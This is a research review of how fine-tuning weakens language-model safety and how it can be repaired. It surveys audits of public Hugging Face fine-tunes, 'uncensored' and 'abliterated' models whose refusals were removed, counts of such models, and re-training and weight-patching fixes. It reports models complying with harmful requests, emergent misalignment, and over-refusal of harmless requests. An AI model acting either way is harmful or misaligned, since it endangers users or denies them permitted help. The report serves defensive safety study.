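Users meet a model through a product, whose settings and filters can hide a change in the weights. Kaplan's Qwen model can reason in writing before it answers, and operators often shorten or switch off this reasoning to save money. He tested the fine-tuned copies on new medical questions both ways and measured how many answers were harmful:

| Share of harmful advice in the training data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
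|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers with reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers with reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

A company that tested the 75% copy with reasoning on would have found almost nothing wrong. If it later switched reasoning off, the same weights would have given harmful answers to about two in five of these questions. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no written reasoning, mainly changed the model's direct answers, or that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect. His study covers only one small reasoning model, so the gap may differ in larger ones, but testing both settings takes little effort. Fraser and colleagues also recommend testing at every setting that users can change.

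The test's format should also match the product's. If a fine-tuned model only returns a letter, its free-text replies to harmful requests show little about how it will behave in use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the model's task.

Filters and checks outside the weights can make a fine-tuned model look safer than it is on its own. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service, which cost $17.42 per run on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly. Unlike the open-weight models, it complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. The service's log showed that OpenAI had evaluated each new model against its usage policies before making it available. The researchers suspected that there were further safeguards during or after training, but without access to OpenAI's system they could not separate the effects of these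 safeguards from those of fine-tuning. When the fine-tuned models did comply with requests for hate speech, some of their answers were more toxic than anything the original model had written.

The result for the whole product is the relevant one for a business that uses such a service, but a business that publishes its modified weights also needs a test without the filters and system prompt. The provider's usage rules can also disrupt tests run through its service. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of the benchmark's questions, and the researchers had to finish without ten of those questions.

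## What tests of publicly shared modified models have found

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers modified the models themselves, so they knew the data and training settings. People who download a modified model usually get a stranger's work, often with no record of how it was made. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 21% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, go to models made by supervised fine-tuning, and 7% to models modified at least twice. Two studies tested publicly shared modified models and got very different results.

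### An audit of public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi carried out the audit for *Safety Direction Adapter* to measure the damage their repair method would have to undo. In January 2026 they ranked recent models with 1 to 2 billion weights on Hugging Face by number of derivatives. The four leading families had 2,688 fine-tuned derivatives between them. A keyword filter kept the 1,298 whose model cards (the descriptions published with the models) mentioned fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model to check whether each card documented the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety measures.

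From the better-documented models, Han and Takahashi picked a varied set by hand in two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They later added four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. They compared each model with the official assistant version from the same family. Of their 15 benchmarks, five cover harmful requests, five hacking, three over-refusal and two general ability. Every score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is always better, so a higher over-refusal score means that the model accepts more harmless requests. The table gives the average change from the official model in points:

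| Family | Safety | Hacking | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

On average, the four small modified Qwen models were as safe as the official one but much less useful. They accepted 26.3% of the harmless requests, compared with 46.4% for the official model, and each of the four accepted fewer than the official model did. A test that measured only compliance with harmful requests would have missed this. General ability fell in every model family, but the official Llama-3.2-1B scored only 16.9, so its score is a poor baseline for measuring lost ability.

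The Llama average covers eight "fine-tunes," but one of them is the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had not yet trained as an assistant. Without it, the average safety loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1. Two more of the eight probably started from that pretrained model too. In the one grid of weights that Han and Takahashi compared, these two and the pretrained model differ from the official assistant by exactly the same amount, 18.3%, while the other five differ by 0.9% to 3.8%. Without all three, the average loss is 0.9 points.

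Most of the Llama gap therefore seems to come from models that never had Meta's safety training, rather than from models that lost it. This makes the average only weak evidence that fine-tuning erodes safety, though the distinction makes little difference to someone who downloads one of these models.

### Models that don't match their labels

Individual models often behaved differently from what their names or cards suggest:

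| Model | Stated purpose | Change in safety | Change in over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama, 1B) | Conversation, trained on a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| An "abliterated" Llama (1B) | Removal of refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| An "uncensored" Llama (8B) | Removal of refusals | +3.8 | +4.4 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama, 1B) | Following instructions, no safety note | +6.2 | −0.5 |
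| Sushi-Coder (Qwen, 1.7B) | Competitive programming, no safety note | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using software tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |

("Abliterated" is the hobbyists' word for a model whose maker has edited its weights to suppress refusals.)

The model trained on safety data was among the least safe, and the 8-billion-parameter model advertised as uncensored scored slightly safer than the official one. Qwen3-1.7B-FC's safety score was much higher than the official model's, but its over-refusal score was worse by an even larger margin. Its average over all four measures was within a point of the official model's, so the average doesn't show either change.

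Some of these surprising results may be measurement errors. When asked for Pikachu's date of birth, the Aegis model replied with a question about the next full moon, and the judges recorded that it had accepted the request. A coding derivative of Qwen3.5-27B answered a request for messages promoting drug use to teenagers with a string of punctuation marks, and the judges counted this as harmful compliance. They also counted the reply from DynaGuard, a model trained to check conversations against rules, as harmful compliance, even though it began by calling the request a clear violation.

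Three language models judged each answer, and the majority determined its label. On 275,966 answers from the repaired versions of the tested models, all three judges agreed only 22.4% of the time. Nearly every question had two possible labels, so three judges choosing at random would have agreed about 25% of the time. No people labelled a sample of the answers. Han and Takahashi treat the exact differences only as an indication of direction. Inferring a direction is reasonable when a change is large and consistent, such as the Qwen models' over-refusal, but a gap of two or three points could easily disappear with other judges.

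### Internal measurements were a poor guide

Running 15 benchmarks on every download is expensive, so it would help if a quick look inside a model could show whether its safety had changed. Han and Takahashi tried this with the refusal direction. To find it, they took the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1. They then compared the official model with the fine-tuned one:

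similarity = cos(r_official, r_fine-tuned)

A value of 1 means that the two models separate harmful from harmless prompts along the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the small Llamas alone. Sushi-Coder scored 0.97 even though its average across the four measures had fallen by almost 14 points, while a Llama trained to write code scored 0.41 after its average had fallen by about one point.

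Across the 12 small models, the rank correlation between similarity and overall loss was −0.23. With so few models, it would have to reach about −0.59 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The correlation is weak partly because overall loss includes general ability and over-refusal, which a refusal direction may not track. The correlation calculated from the published safety scores alone is about −0.5, which is more promising but could still be due to chance. A model's similarity can also change by around 0.5 depending on the layer chosen. For now, Han and Takahashi are right not to use similarity to decide which models to release.

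### Models made to refuse less

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj studied models whose makers apparently meant to weaken safeguards. He searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" in names, tags and model cards, and kept only models that generate text. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts.

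Sokhansanj tested 20 publicly shared modified models. He chose them with a script that limited the candidates to models that could run on a user's own machine, ranked those in each family by size while favoring recent releases, and selected the top ones. His controls were five official models with between 14 and 70 billion weights. He used DeepSeek R1 to draft the test prompts, then edited them into a final set of 50. He avoided the standard benchmarks because people who remove safeguards may have trained their models on them.

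The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the official models with 19.2%. The official average would be about 14% without one poorly aligned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which complied with 39%. On plainly harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least on requests for biased content. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. The most compliant model was a merge, and it refused less often than one of its component models, which was also tested.

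GPT-5 judged the answers by sorting them into six categories. On 300 answers that Sokhansanj had labelled himself, its labels matched his 99.3% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the next-best judge. Two human experts usually agree much less often than that, so labels from a second person would have made the check more convincing. Still, judging errors of this size are far too small to explain a gap of 61 points.

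Several of the prompts test compliance with particular laws, and many readers would not consider them dangerous. One is a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Judging by their names, only about four of the 20 modified models derive directly from one of the five controls, so most were not compared with the model they were made from. The averages therefore show that models of this kind comply far more often than typical official models, but not how much each modification changed the original model.

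### Why the results are so far apart

The makers' intentions explain part of the difference. Most of the models in the audit were meant for coding, tool use or conversation, while Sokhansanj looked for models advertised as unrestricted. But the audit included four models whose makers had tried to remove refusals, and these scored on average only 1.2 points lower on safety than the official versions. Either those four attempts were unusually ineffective or the two studies measured different things.

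The tests differed in that all but three of Sokhansanj's prompts were direct requests, which official models usually refuse, while the audit's safety benchmarks also included many prompts designed to get past safeguards. The official Llama-3.2-1B complied with about 44% of the audit's harmful requests, and the official Qwen3.5-27B with 45%, which left less room for a modification to increase compliance. The audit also gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which could have restored some refusals in models that rarely refuse without one.

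Unreliable judges shrink differences as well. Suppose a judge labels each answer correctly with probability a, and is equally likely to err in either direction. If a model's true harmful-compliance rate is p, the measured rate is

a · p + (1 − a)(1 − p)

and the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by 2a − 1. With a judge that is right 75% of the time, a true gap of 60 points looks like 30. At 55%, it looks like 6. The low agreement between the audit's judges makes shrinkage of this kind likely, although nobody has measured how accurate they were.

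Sokhansanj counted nonsensical answers as non-compliance, while the audit sometimes counted them as compliance, which would tend to make the audit's gaps larger. Model size is probably a minor factor, since the audit found small safety gaps at 27 billion weights too.

For models advertised as unrestricted, Sokhansanj's result is more convincing than the audit's, because he used simpler requests and a judge he had checked. His result does not cover ordinary fine-tunes. The audit is better evidence on those, but mainly for the direction of large changes.

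### How many unrestricted models there are

Several groups have counted deliberately unrestricted models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most detailed recent count, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, has an earlier one. An NPR report carried by WXXI News gave the number of models listed as abliterated in May 2026. That number was about 600 in 2024.

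| Source | Data up to | Repositories | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | About March 2025 | 11,598 | Uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text-generating models that matched keywords |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | Keyword matches since January 2024 that GPT-5 then classified as uncensored |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models only |

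These figures overlap, and they don't form a trend because each count used its own rules. Keyword searches also catch unrelated models. 10a Labs' classifier rejected about 30% of its 17,727 initial candidates. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", but that label doesn't necessarily mean that a model's maker removed any safeguards.

10a Labs found 12,182 repositories, of which 3,471 were original modifications, 8,164 were compressed copies of those originals and 547 were merges. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but removing one copy has little effect when others remain under different accounts. People published about 89 originals a month until a tool that automates modification appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the following four and a half months.

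The 10a Labs count is just under 0.5% of the 2,669,509 public model repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026) found on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026.

Download counts are harder to interpret. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for the repositories in his study, though about a tenth had no figures. That is only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular official model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. A few very popular models raise that average, and even the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the creator of one guardrail-removal tool claims that more than 3,500 models made with it have been downloaded 13 million times.

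Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the totals, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of people adds only one download. Other sites also distribute the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an unrestricted model. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program with its own library of models, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

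### What the model cards report

Few of the model cards in the audit's search mentioned safety. The language model judged that 147 of the 2,688 small derivatives, or 5.5%, had a card that mentioned a safety aim or measure. The figure was 9.7% for derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and 9.1% for those of Qwen3.5-27B. These figures overstate how many makers had tested for safety, because they count any mention of a safety aim or measure. In the final selection, some of the safety notes that Han and Takahashi recorded as present were statements that the maker had removed the model's refusals.

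Studies of models in general, not just derivatives, disagree about how common safety information is. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a safety risk assessment for 9,555 of about 97,900 Hugging Face models, or 9.8%. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found some mention of safety evaluation on about 65% of 100 cards, though often a superficial one. Those 100 cards were chosen to cover many types of model, so they probably include a larger share of well-documented models than Hugging Face as a whole, and a passing mention is easier to provide than a completed risk assessment.

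*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the safety sections of many model cards give a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, but don't explain how anyone tested it or when it fails. The cards rarely explain which of a model's safety behaviors came from its parent model. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones.

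None of these studies counted how many derivatives report safety test results. Judging by the audit's figures, the share is probably well under one in ten. A safety note wouldn't have helped much in choosing among the audited models, since the Aegis model had one and Vikhr-Instruct did not.

### Which models nobody sampled

Neither study drew a random sample of the models people use. Han and Takahashi chose from well-documented models and deliberately included unsafe ones, so their averages apply to the models they chose, not to Hugging Face as a whole. Even if the eight small Llama models had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the average safety change would run from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 1. Sokhansanj chose the largest and newest models in each family, and his search could find only models that carried one of his keywords.

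Modified models of the most common size have been tested the least. Models with about 8 billion weights were the largest group in Sokhansanj's collection, and 10a Labs found that 41% of its entries had between 3 and 8 billion. But the smallest model Sokhansanj tested had 14 billion, and the audit included only four derivatives of the most common size. Both studies also missed the typical undocumented fine-tune, whose maker did not intend to change its safety and wrote nothing about it. Drawing models at random in proportion to their downloads and testing each against its actual parent would give a better estimate.

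## Re-alignment by further training

If a fine-tuned model has started answering harmful requests, its developers can often train it to refuse them again. Developers who haven't started fine-tuning can try to prevent the model from losing its refusals. Adding some safety examples to the training data takes the fewest resources, and a full new round of preference training takes the most. Most methods in between either train the model on refusals again or keep its behaviour close to the parent model's.

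### Mixing in safety examples

A safety example is usually a harmful request paired with a refusal. Adding such examples to the training data pushes the model to keep refusing harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bianchi and colleagues, which found that safety examples equal to at most 5% of the task data were enough, and that larger shares could make a model refuse harmless requests.

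Alssum and colleagues tested the method on a Llama 2 model they had aligned themselves. They fine-tuned it on school mathematics, but made 10% of the data harmful requests with harmful answers. The model then complied with 76.7% of harmful test requests. With safety examples mixed in, it complied with 5.8%, and the share of mathematics problems it solved fell only from 22.4% to 21.4%. Fewer safety examples may be enough, since two more elaborate methods that also use them kept harmful compliance below 4% when the researchers cut the number from 250 to 50.

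### Penalising drift from the parent

A drift penalty needs no refusals in the data. It changes the fine-tuning loss to the average over the dataset of

α · [−log π(y | x)] + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for a request x and the dataset's answer y. The second is the drift penalty from preference training, except that π_ref is now a frozen copy of the parent. The weights α and β balance the two terms. If β is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning, and if α is zero, nothing in the loss pushes the model to change.

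A fixed β treats a recipe and a request for malware alike. Goel and colleagues instead raise it for risky examples:

β = 0.1 + 0.8s, α = 1 − β

Here s is a risk score from 0 to 1. One version computes s with a small classifier that reads the parent's internal activity just before the parent answers. Another uses a separate language model to judge the answers.

When Goel and colleagues trained five models on 300 openly harmful examples, harmful compliance rose to about 97% with ordinary fine-tuning but only to between 1.7% and 9.1% with the adaptive penalty. Adapting β may have contributed little to that result. With β fixed at 0.9, two of the models had rates of 9.3% and 6.7%, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% when β was adaptive. An adaptive penalty should help more on ordinary data, where it can weaken and let the model learn.

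The results for harmless mathematics data are much less impressive:

| Model | Harmful compliance: parent | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adaptive penalty | Mathematics accuracy: parent | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 86.7% | 65.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.4% | 73.6% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.0% | 72.6% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
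| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 89.2% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 64.7% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The penalty protected the two Llama models well, but Phi and the larger Qwen model still lost much of their safety. A likely reason is that the risk score measures harmful content. Mathematics problems contain none, so β stays near its minimum while the weights drift. Wang and colleagues found that harmless-looking examples can still move a model in a harmful direction.

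Fine-tuning also made four of the five models worse at the mathematics it was meant to teach. The adaptive penalty reduced this loss, so Goel and colleagues can fairly say it preserves more skill than ordinary fine-tuning. But in those four cases, a developer who wanted a mathematics model would have done better to keep the parent model.

The classifier version took no longer than ordinary training but needed about twice the memory. Storing the parent's predictions in advance cut the extra memory to 25%, but Goel and colleagues estimate that the predictions for 300 long examples would take up 74 gigabytes. At that rate, 50,000 such examples would need about 12 terabytes.

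### Methods from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to teach a model new tasks without it forgetting how to do old ones. Alssum and colleagues adapted six continual learning methods to safety, and four of these show the main options.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes important weights expensive to move:

task loss + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ,safe is its value in the aligned model, and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's safety training depends on it. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

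Learning without Forgetting (LwF) lets the weights move but tries to keep the model's internal activity the same:

task loss + β · ‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

h(x) is the list of numbers in the model's last hidden layer when it processes a request x from the customer's data, and h_safe(x) is the aligned model's list for the same request. This method needs no stored safety examples.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful requests together with the aligned model's logits, the raw scores it gave to every possible next token:

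task loss + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²

f(x) stands for the current model's logits on a stored request and z for the stored ones. The logits include the scores of all the words the aligned model could have used, so each request carries more information than a single written refusal.

A-GEM corrects the training updates and leaves the loss alone. It compares the gradient on the customer's data, g, with the gradient on stored safety examples, g_safe. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves the task would make refusals less probable, and the method replaces g with

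g − (g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe

This removes the conflicting part and leaves a gradient at right angles to g_safe, so a small enough step hardly changes the loss on the stored examples.

Alssum and colleagues also tested Lisa, an existing defence that alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data, and limits how far the weights move in each turn. The table gives their results for Llama 2 and mathematics. A dash means that they did not carry the method forward to that test.

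| Method | Harmful compliance, clean data | Problems solved, clean data | Harmful compliance, 10% harmful data | Over-refusal, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 76.7% | 1.3% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 16.6% | – |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% | 14.4% |
| Lisa | 0% | 19.6% | 1.8% | 18.0% |

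EWC's poor result agrees with Wei and colleagues' experiments, in which freezing the weights responsible for refusals did little to stop fine-tuning from weakening the refusals. A-GEM did well on clean data but much worse when some of the data directly contradicted the refusals it was meant to preserve.

Models trained with DER or Lisa had low rates of harmful compliance but refused many harmless requests that sounded dangerous. After fine-tuning on code, the DER model refused 16.1% of these requests and the Lisa model 23.5%. The model with ordinary fine-tuning refused about 1%, but only because it rarely refused anything. The comparison leaves out the aligned model before fine-tuning, which would be a better baseline, so it's unclear how much of the over-refusal these methods caused.

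LwF appears to avoid the problem, but its results need checking. On all three tasks, its harmful-compliance rates are identical to one decimal place whether the data is clean or partly harmful, which may be a copying error. When the harmful share of the mathematics data was raised to 20%, LwF's rate rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. DER is therefore the safer choice for a company that can't be sure its customers' data is free of harmful examples.

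These experiments also gave the methods the advantage of using the models' original safety data, which developers who download a parent model rarely have. Alssum and colleagues aligned the models themselves, using 10,000 examples, half of them harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and drew the stored examples from the same set. Developers without that data can still collect harmful requests and record the parent's responses, but those requests may not cover everything the parent learned to refuse.

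### Repair with a single example

Some repairs start only after fine-tuning has finished. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) claims that a single safety example can fully restore a model's safety. The example is a question about bypassing security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. The researchers trained damaged models on it for ten passes, which took a minute or two.

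| Parent | Harmful compliance: parent | After database-query training | After repair | After training on 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair changed scores on the fine-tuned tasks by at most 0.3 percentage points. It also worked on GPT-4.1 with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires.

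To find the example, Zhang and colleagues searched 256 candidates for the one that would bring a model's responses to harmful requests closest to the parent's while keeping its task responses close to those of the fine-tuned model. The same example then worked for every model, so other developers could reuse it without repeating the search. Results varied with the example chosen. On a Llama 2 model that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests, training on a refusal about illegal activity reduced the rate to 0.6%, but training on one about malware reduced it only to 16.4%.

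Zhang and colleagues explain the effect using the gradient, the direction in which an example pushes the weights. For a refusal, most of the gradient lies in a few directions. The main directions for a single general refusal overlapped with those for the whole set by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. One refusal therefore pushes the weights in roughly the same direction as hundreds do. Some of this overlap may come from similar wording, because one Llama 2 model wrote all the refusals in the set.

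The repair seems to do more than restore a refusal's opening words, even if refusals depend mainly on those words. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models to begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. The repair reduced harmful compliance from 96.4% to zero for Llama and from 100% to 11% for Qwen. These models already opened with a refusal, so the repair must have changed what came next, perhaps by teaching them to stop after the refusal.

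The measurements still do not fully support the claim of full recovery. Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired models on two sets of direct harmful requests, the fine-tuned tasks, general knowledge and 80 open-ended questions, but did not measure over-refusal. The repaired models complied with fewer harmful requests than their parent models did, and training for ten passes over a single refusal could have made them refuse too readily. Their general scores did not change, so they do not refuse everything, but those tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

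The measures also leave out long conversations, disguised requests and whether the repair survives another round of fine-tuning. Zero failures in 330 requests is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%. The results support the narrower claim that one well-chosen example can restore refusals of direct harmful requests.

Published rankings of these methods don't carry over well between experiments. Lisa reduced harmful compliance from 66% to zero in Alssum and colleagues' test on clean mathematics data, but only from 15.4% to 12.0% in Zhang and colleagues' test on database queries. Goel and colleagues found that Lisa left rates of 63% to 69% after training on purely harmful data. The data and models differed, and Zhang's and Goel's groups were comparing Lisa with their own methods.

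### Repairing emergent misalignment

Training on refusal examples is the wrong fix for a model with emergent misalignment, because such a model may refuse harmful requests and still give harmful answers to innocent questions. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead tested further training on good answers, using a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

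Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour became less common, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps, about five times as many as the secure-code result took.

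The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Good data from an unrelated subject may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour while leaving much of the original fault in place. The researchers do not claim that light fine-tuning fixes other types of misalignment.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether such rapid recovery is real. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the model recovered within about 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

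The experiment used one model, and its misalignment scores come from eight questions and one automatic judge, so it doesn't overturn OpenAI's result. But it shows that a repair can seem to work because of a superficial feature of the data. A developer should match the length and style of the good and bad examples, then test whether the repair lasts.

Stopping the original fine-tuning earlier could make re-alignment unnecessary. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and it appeared after the model had nearly finished learning its task. With medical data, stopping early kept untruthful answers from spreading in 67% of cases, but the harm was harder to separate from the task.

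### A new round of preference training

Preference training compares two answers, so the same dataset can discourage both harmful compliance and over-refusal. The preferred answer might be a refusal when a request is harmful and a helpful reply when it only sounds dangerous.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this cheaper by doing without a separate reward model. For each request x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

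−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

The first inner logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred answer, y⁺, is under the model in training, π, than under the frozen reference model, π_ref. The second measures the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns the gap between them, scaled by β, into a probability that a judge would prefer y⁺. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the reference to give the same probability.

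This loss follows from the formula for the optimal model under ordinary preference training. Solving that formula for the reward gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to x. The constant cancels when the loss subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, so the model's own probabilities can replace the reward model.

When training begins, π and π_ref are normally identical, so both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes a refusal ten times more probable and a harmful answer a thousand times less probable, the loss falls to about 0.34. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall when both answers become less probable. Rao and colleagues cite work by Ren and Sutherland (2024) showing that long DPO training can make even the desired answers less likely.

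A developer who repairs a modified model also has to choose a reference model to keep it close to during training. Using a frozen copy of the modified model helps protect its new skill, but that copy's safety has already weakened. The parent model is a safer reference, but staying close to it can undo some of what the modified model learned in fine-tuning.

Paying people to judge answers is often the largest expense. If two people each spend three minutes comparing each of 10,000 pairs of answers, the work takes 1,000 hours. Assuming rates of $30 an hour, or $150 for clinicians, that costs $30,000 or $150,000, excluding recruitment, training and checking. By comparison, Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on OpenAI's commercial service cost less than $40 each.

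Public preference datasets and automatic judges cost much less. But a public dataset records what people thought of other models' answers, which may not include the mistakes this model makes, and an automatic judge adds its own errors to the training. Alssum, Goel, Zhang and their colleagues did not compare their repairs with a full new round of preference training, so it's hard to say how much safer the extra spending would make the model.

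### Two re-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The model avoided many subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Two American companies trained it further to answer questions on those subjects and published the results.

The AI search company Perplexity called its version of DeepSeek R1 "R1 1776". Human experts identified about 300 censored topics, according to the company's account in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. The company used these topics to build a detection system, which gathered 40,000 prompts in several languages. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* notes that Perplexity did not disclose exactly where it got the new answers.

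Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 prompts on sensitive subjects. Human annotators and automatic judges assessed how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity also reports that mathematics and reasoning scores stayed level with R1's. The card mentions no test of harmful requests, so it does not show whether training the model to stop evading political questions also weakened refusals that most people would want to keep.

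Microsoft tried to remove R1's political refusals and improve its other refusals at the same time. The model card for Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* lists 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples from Tulu 3, a public training collection, and about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where people had reported bias. According to Microsoft's Azure model catalogue, R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets. Neither company's description mentions a new round of preference training.

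Microsoft tested the model on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages, 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and general reasoning tasks. It reports that the model gave fewer harmful answers than either R1 or R1 1776, but it gives the detailed scores only in charts and mentions no human raters. Microsoft also writes in the model card that the model "blocked 99.3% of samples" on the sensitive topics, almost certainly meaning "unblocked".

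Microsoft also tested R1 1776 and found a significant drop on Chinese-language mathematics problems, although Perplexity had reported no loss of reasoning ability. Different benchmarks could explain the disagreement, and Microsoft was promoting a rival version. That version, MAI-DS-R1, is hard for outsiders to check. OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI*, a listing on a site that connects users to hosted models, shows that no provider there had served it since 12 December 2025, so a tester would probably have to run all 671 billion weights on their own hardware.

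## Re-alignment by changing weights without training

Re-training takes data, hardware and time, so researchers have looked for ways to calculate repaired weights directly. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to a damaged model with 3 billion weights, and the slowest took 17 seconds. Their software library, SafeTune, runs many repair methods under the same tests.

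Whoever makes a patch can do so without the data that weakened the model, but needs the modified weights and at least one related model to compare them with, usually the parent. Someone who downloads a model of unknown origin therefore can't use most of these methods.

### Adding a safety vector

A safety vector is the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of an unaligned counterpart:

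s = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

The aligned model is often the parent, and the counterpart is a version of it that rarely refuses. RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria published in 2024, adds a scaled copy of the vector to the modified weights:

θ_repaired = θ_modified + γs

The strength, γ, sets how much of the vector to add. This is the same task arithmetic that people use to merge models, except that the vector represents safety instead of a skill. Models made from the same parent have corresponding weights in the same positions, so the same vector can be added to all of them.

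Suppose a model has only two weights, the first for a medical task and the second for refusals. The parent's weights are (1, 2). Fine-tuning on medical letters changes them to (1.8, 1.1), which improves the task and weakens refusals. The unaligned counterpart is at (1, 0.5), so the safety vector is (0, 1.5). With a strength of 0.5, the repair gives

(1.8, 1.1) + 0.5 · (0, 1.5) = (1.8, 1.85)

The refusal weight regains 0.75 of the 0.9 it had lost, and the task weight stays where it was.

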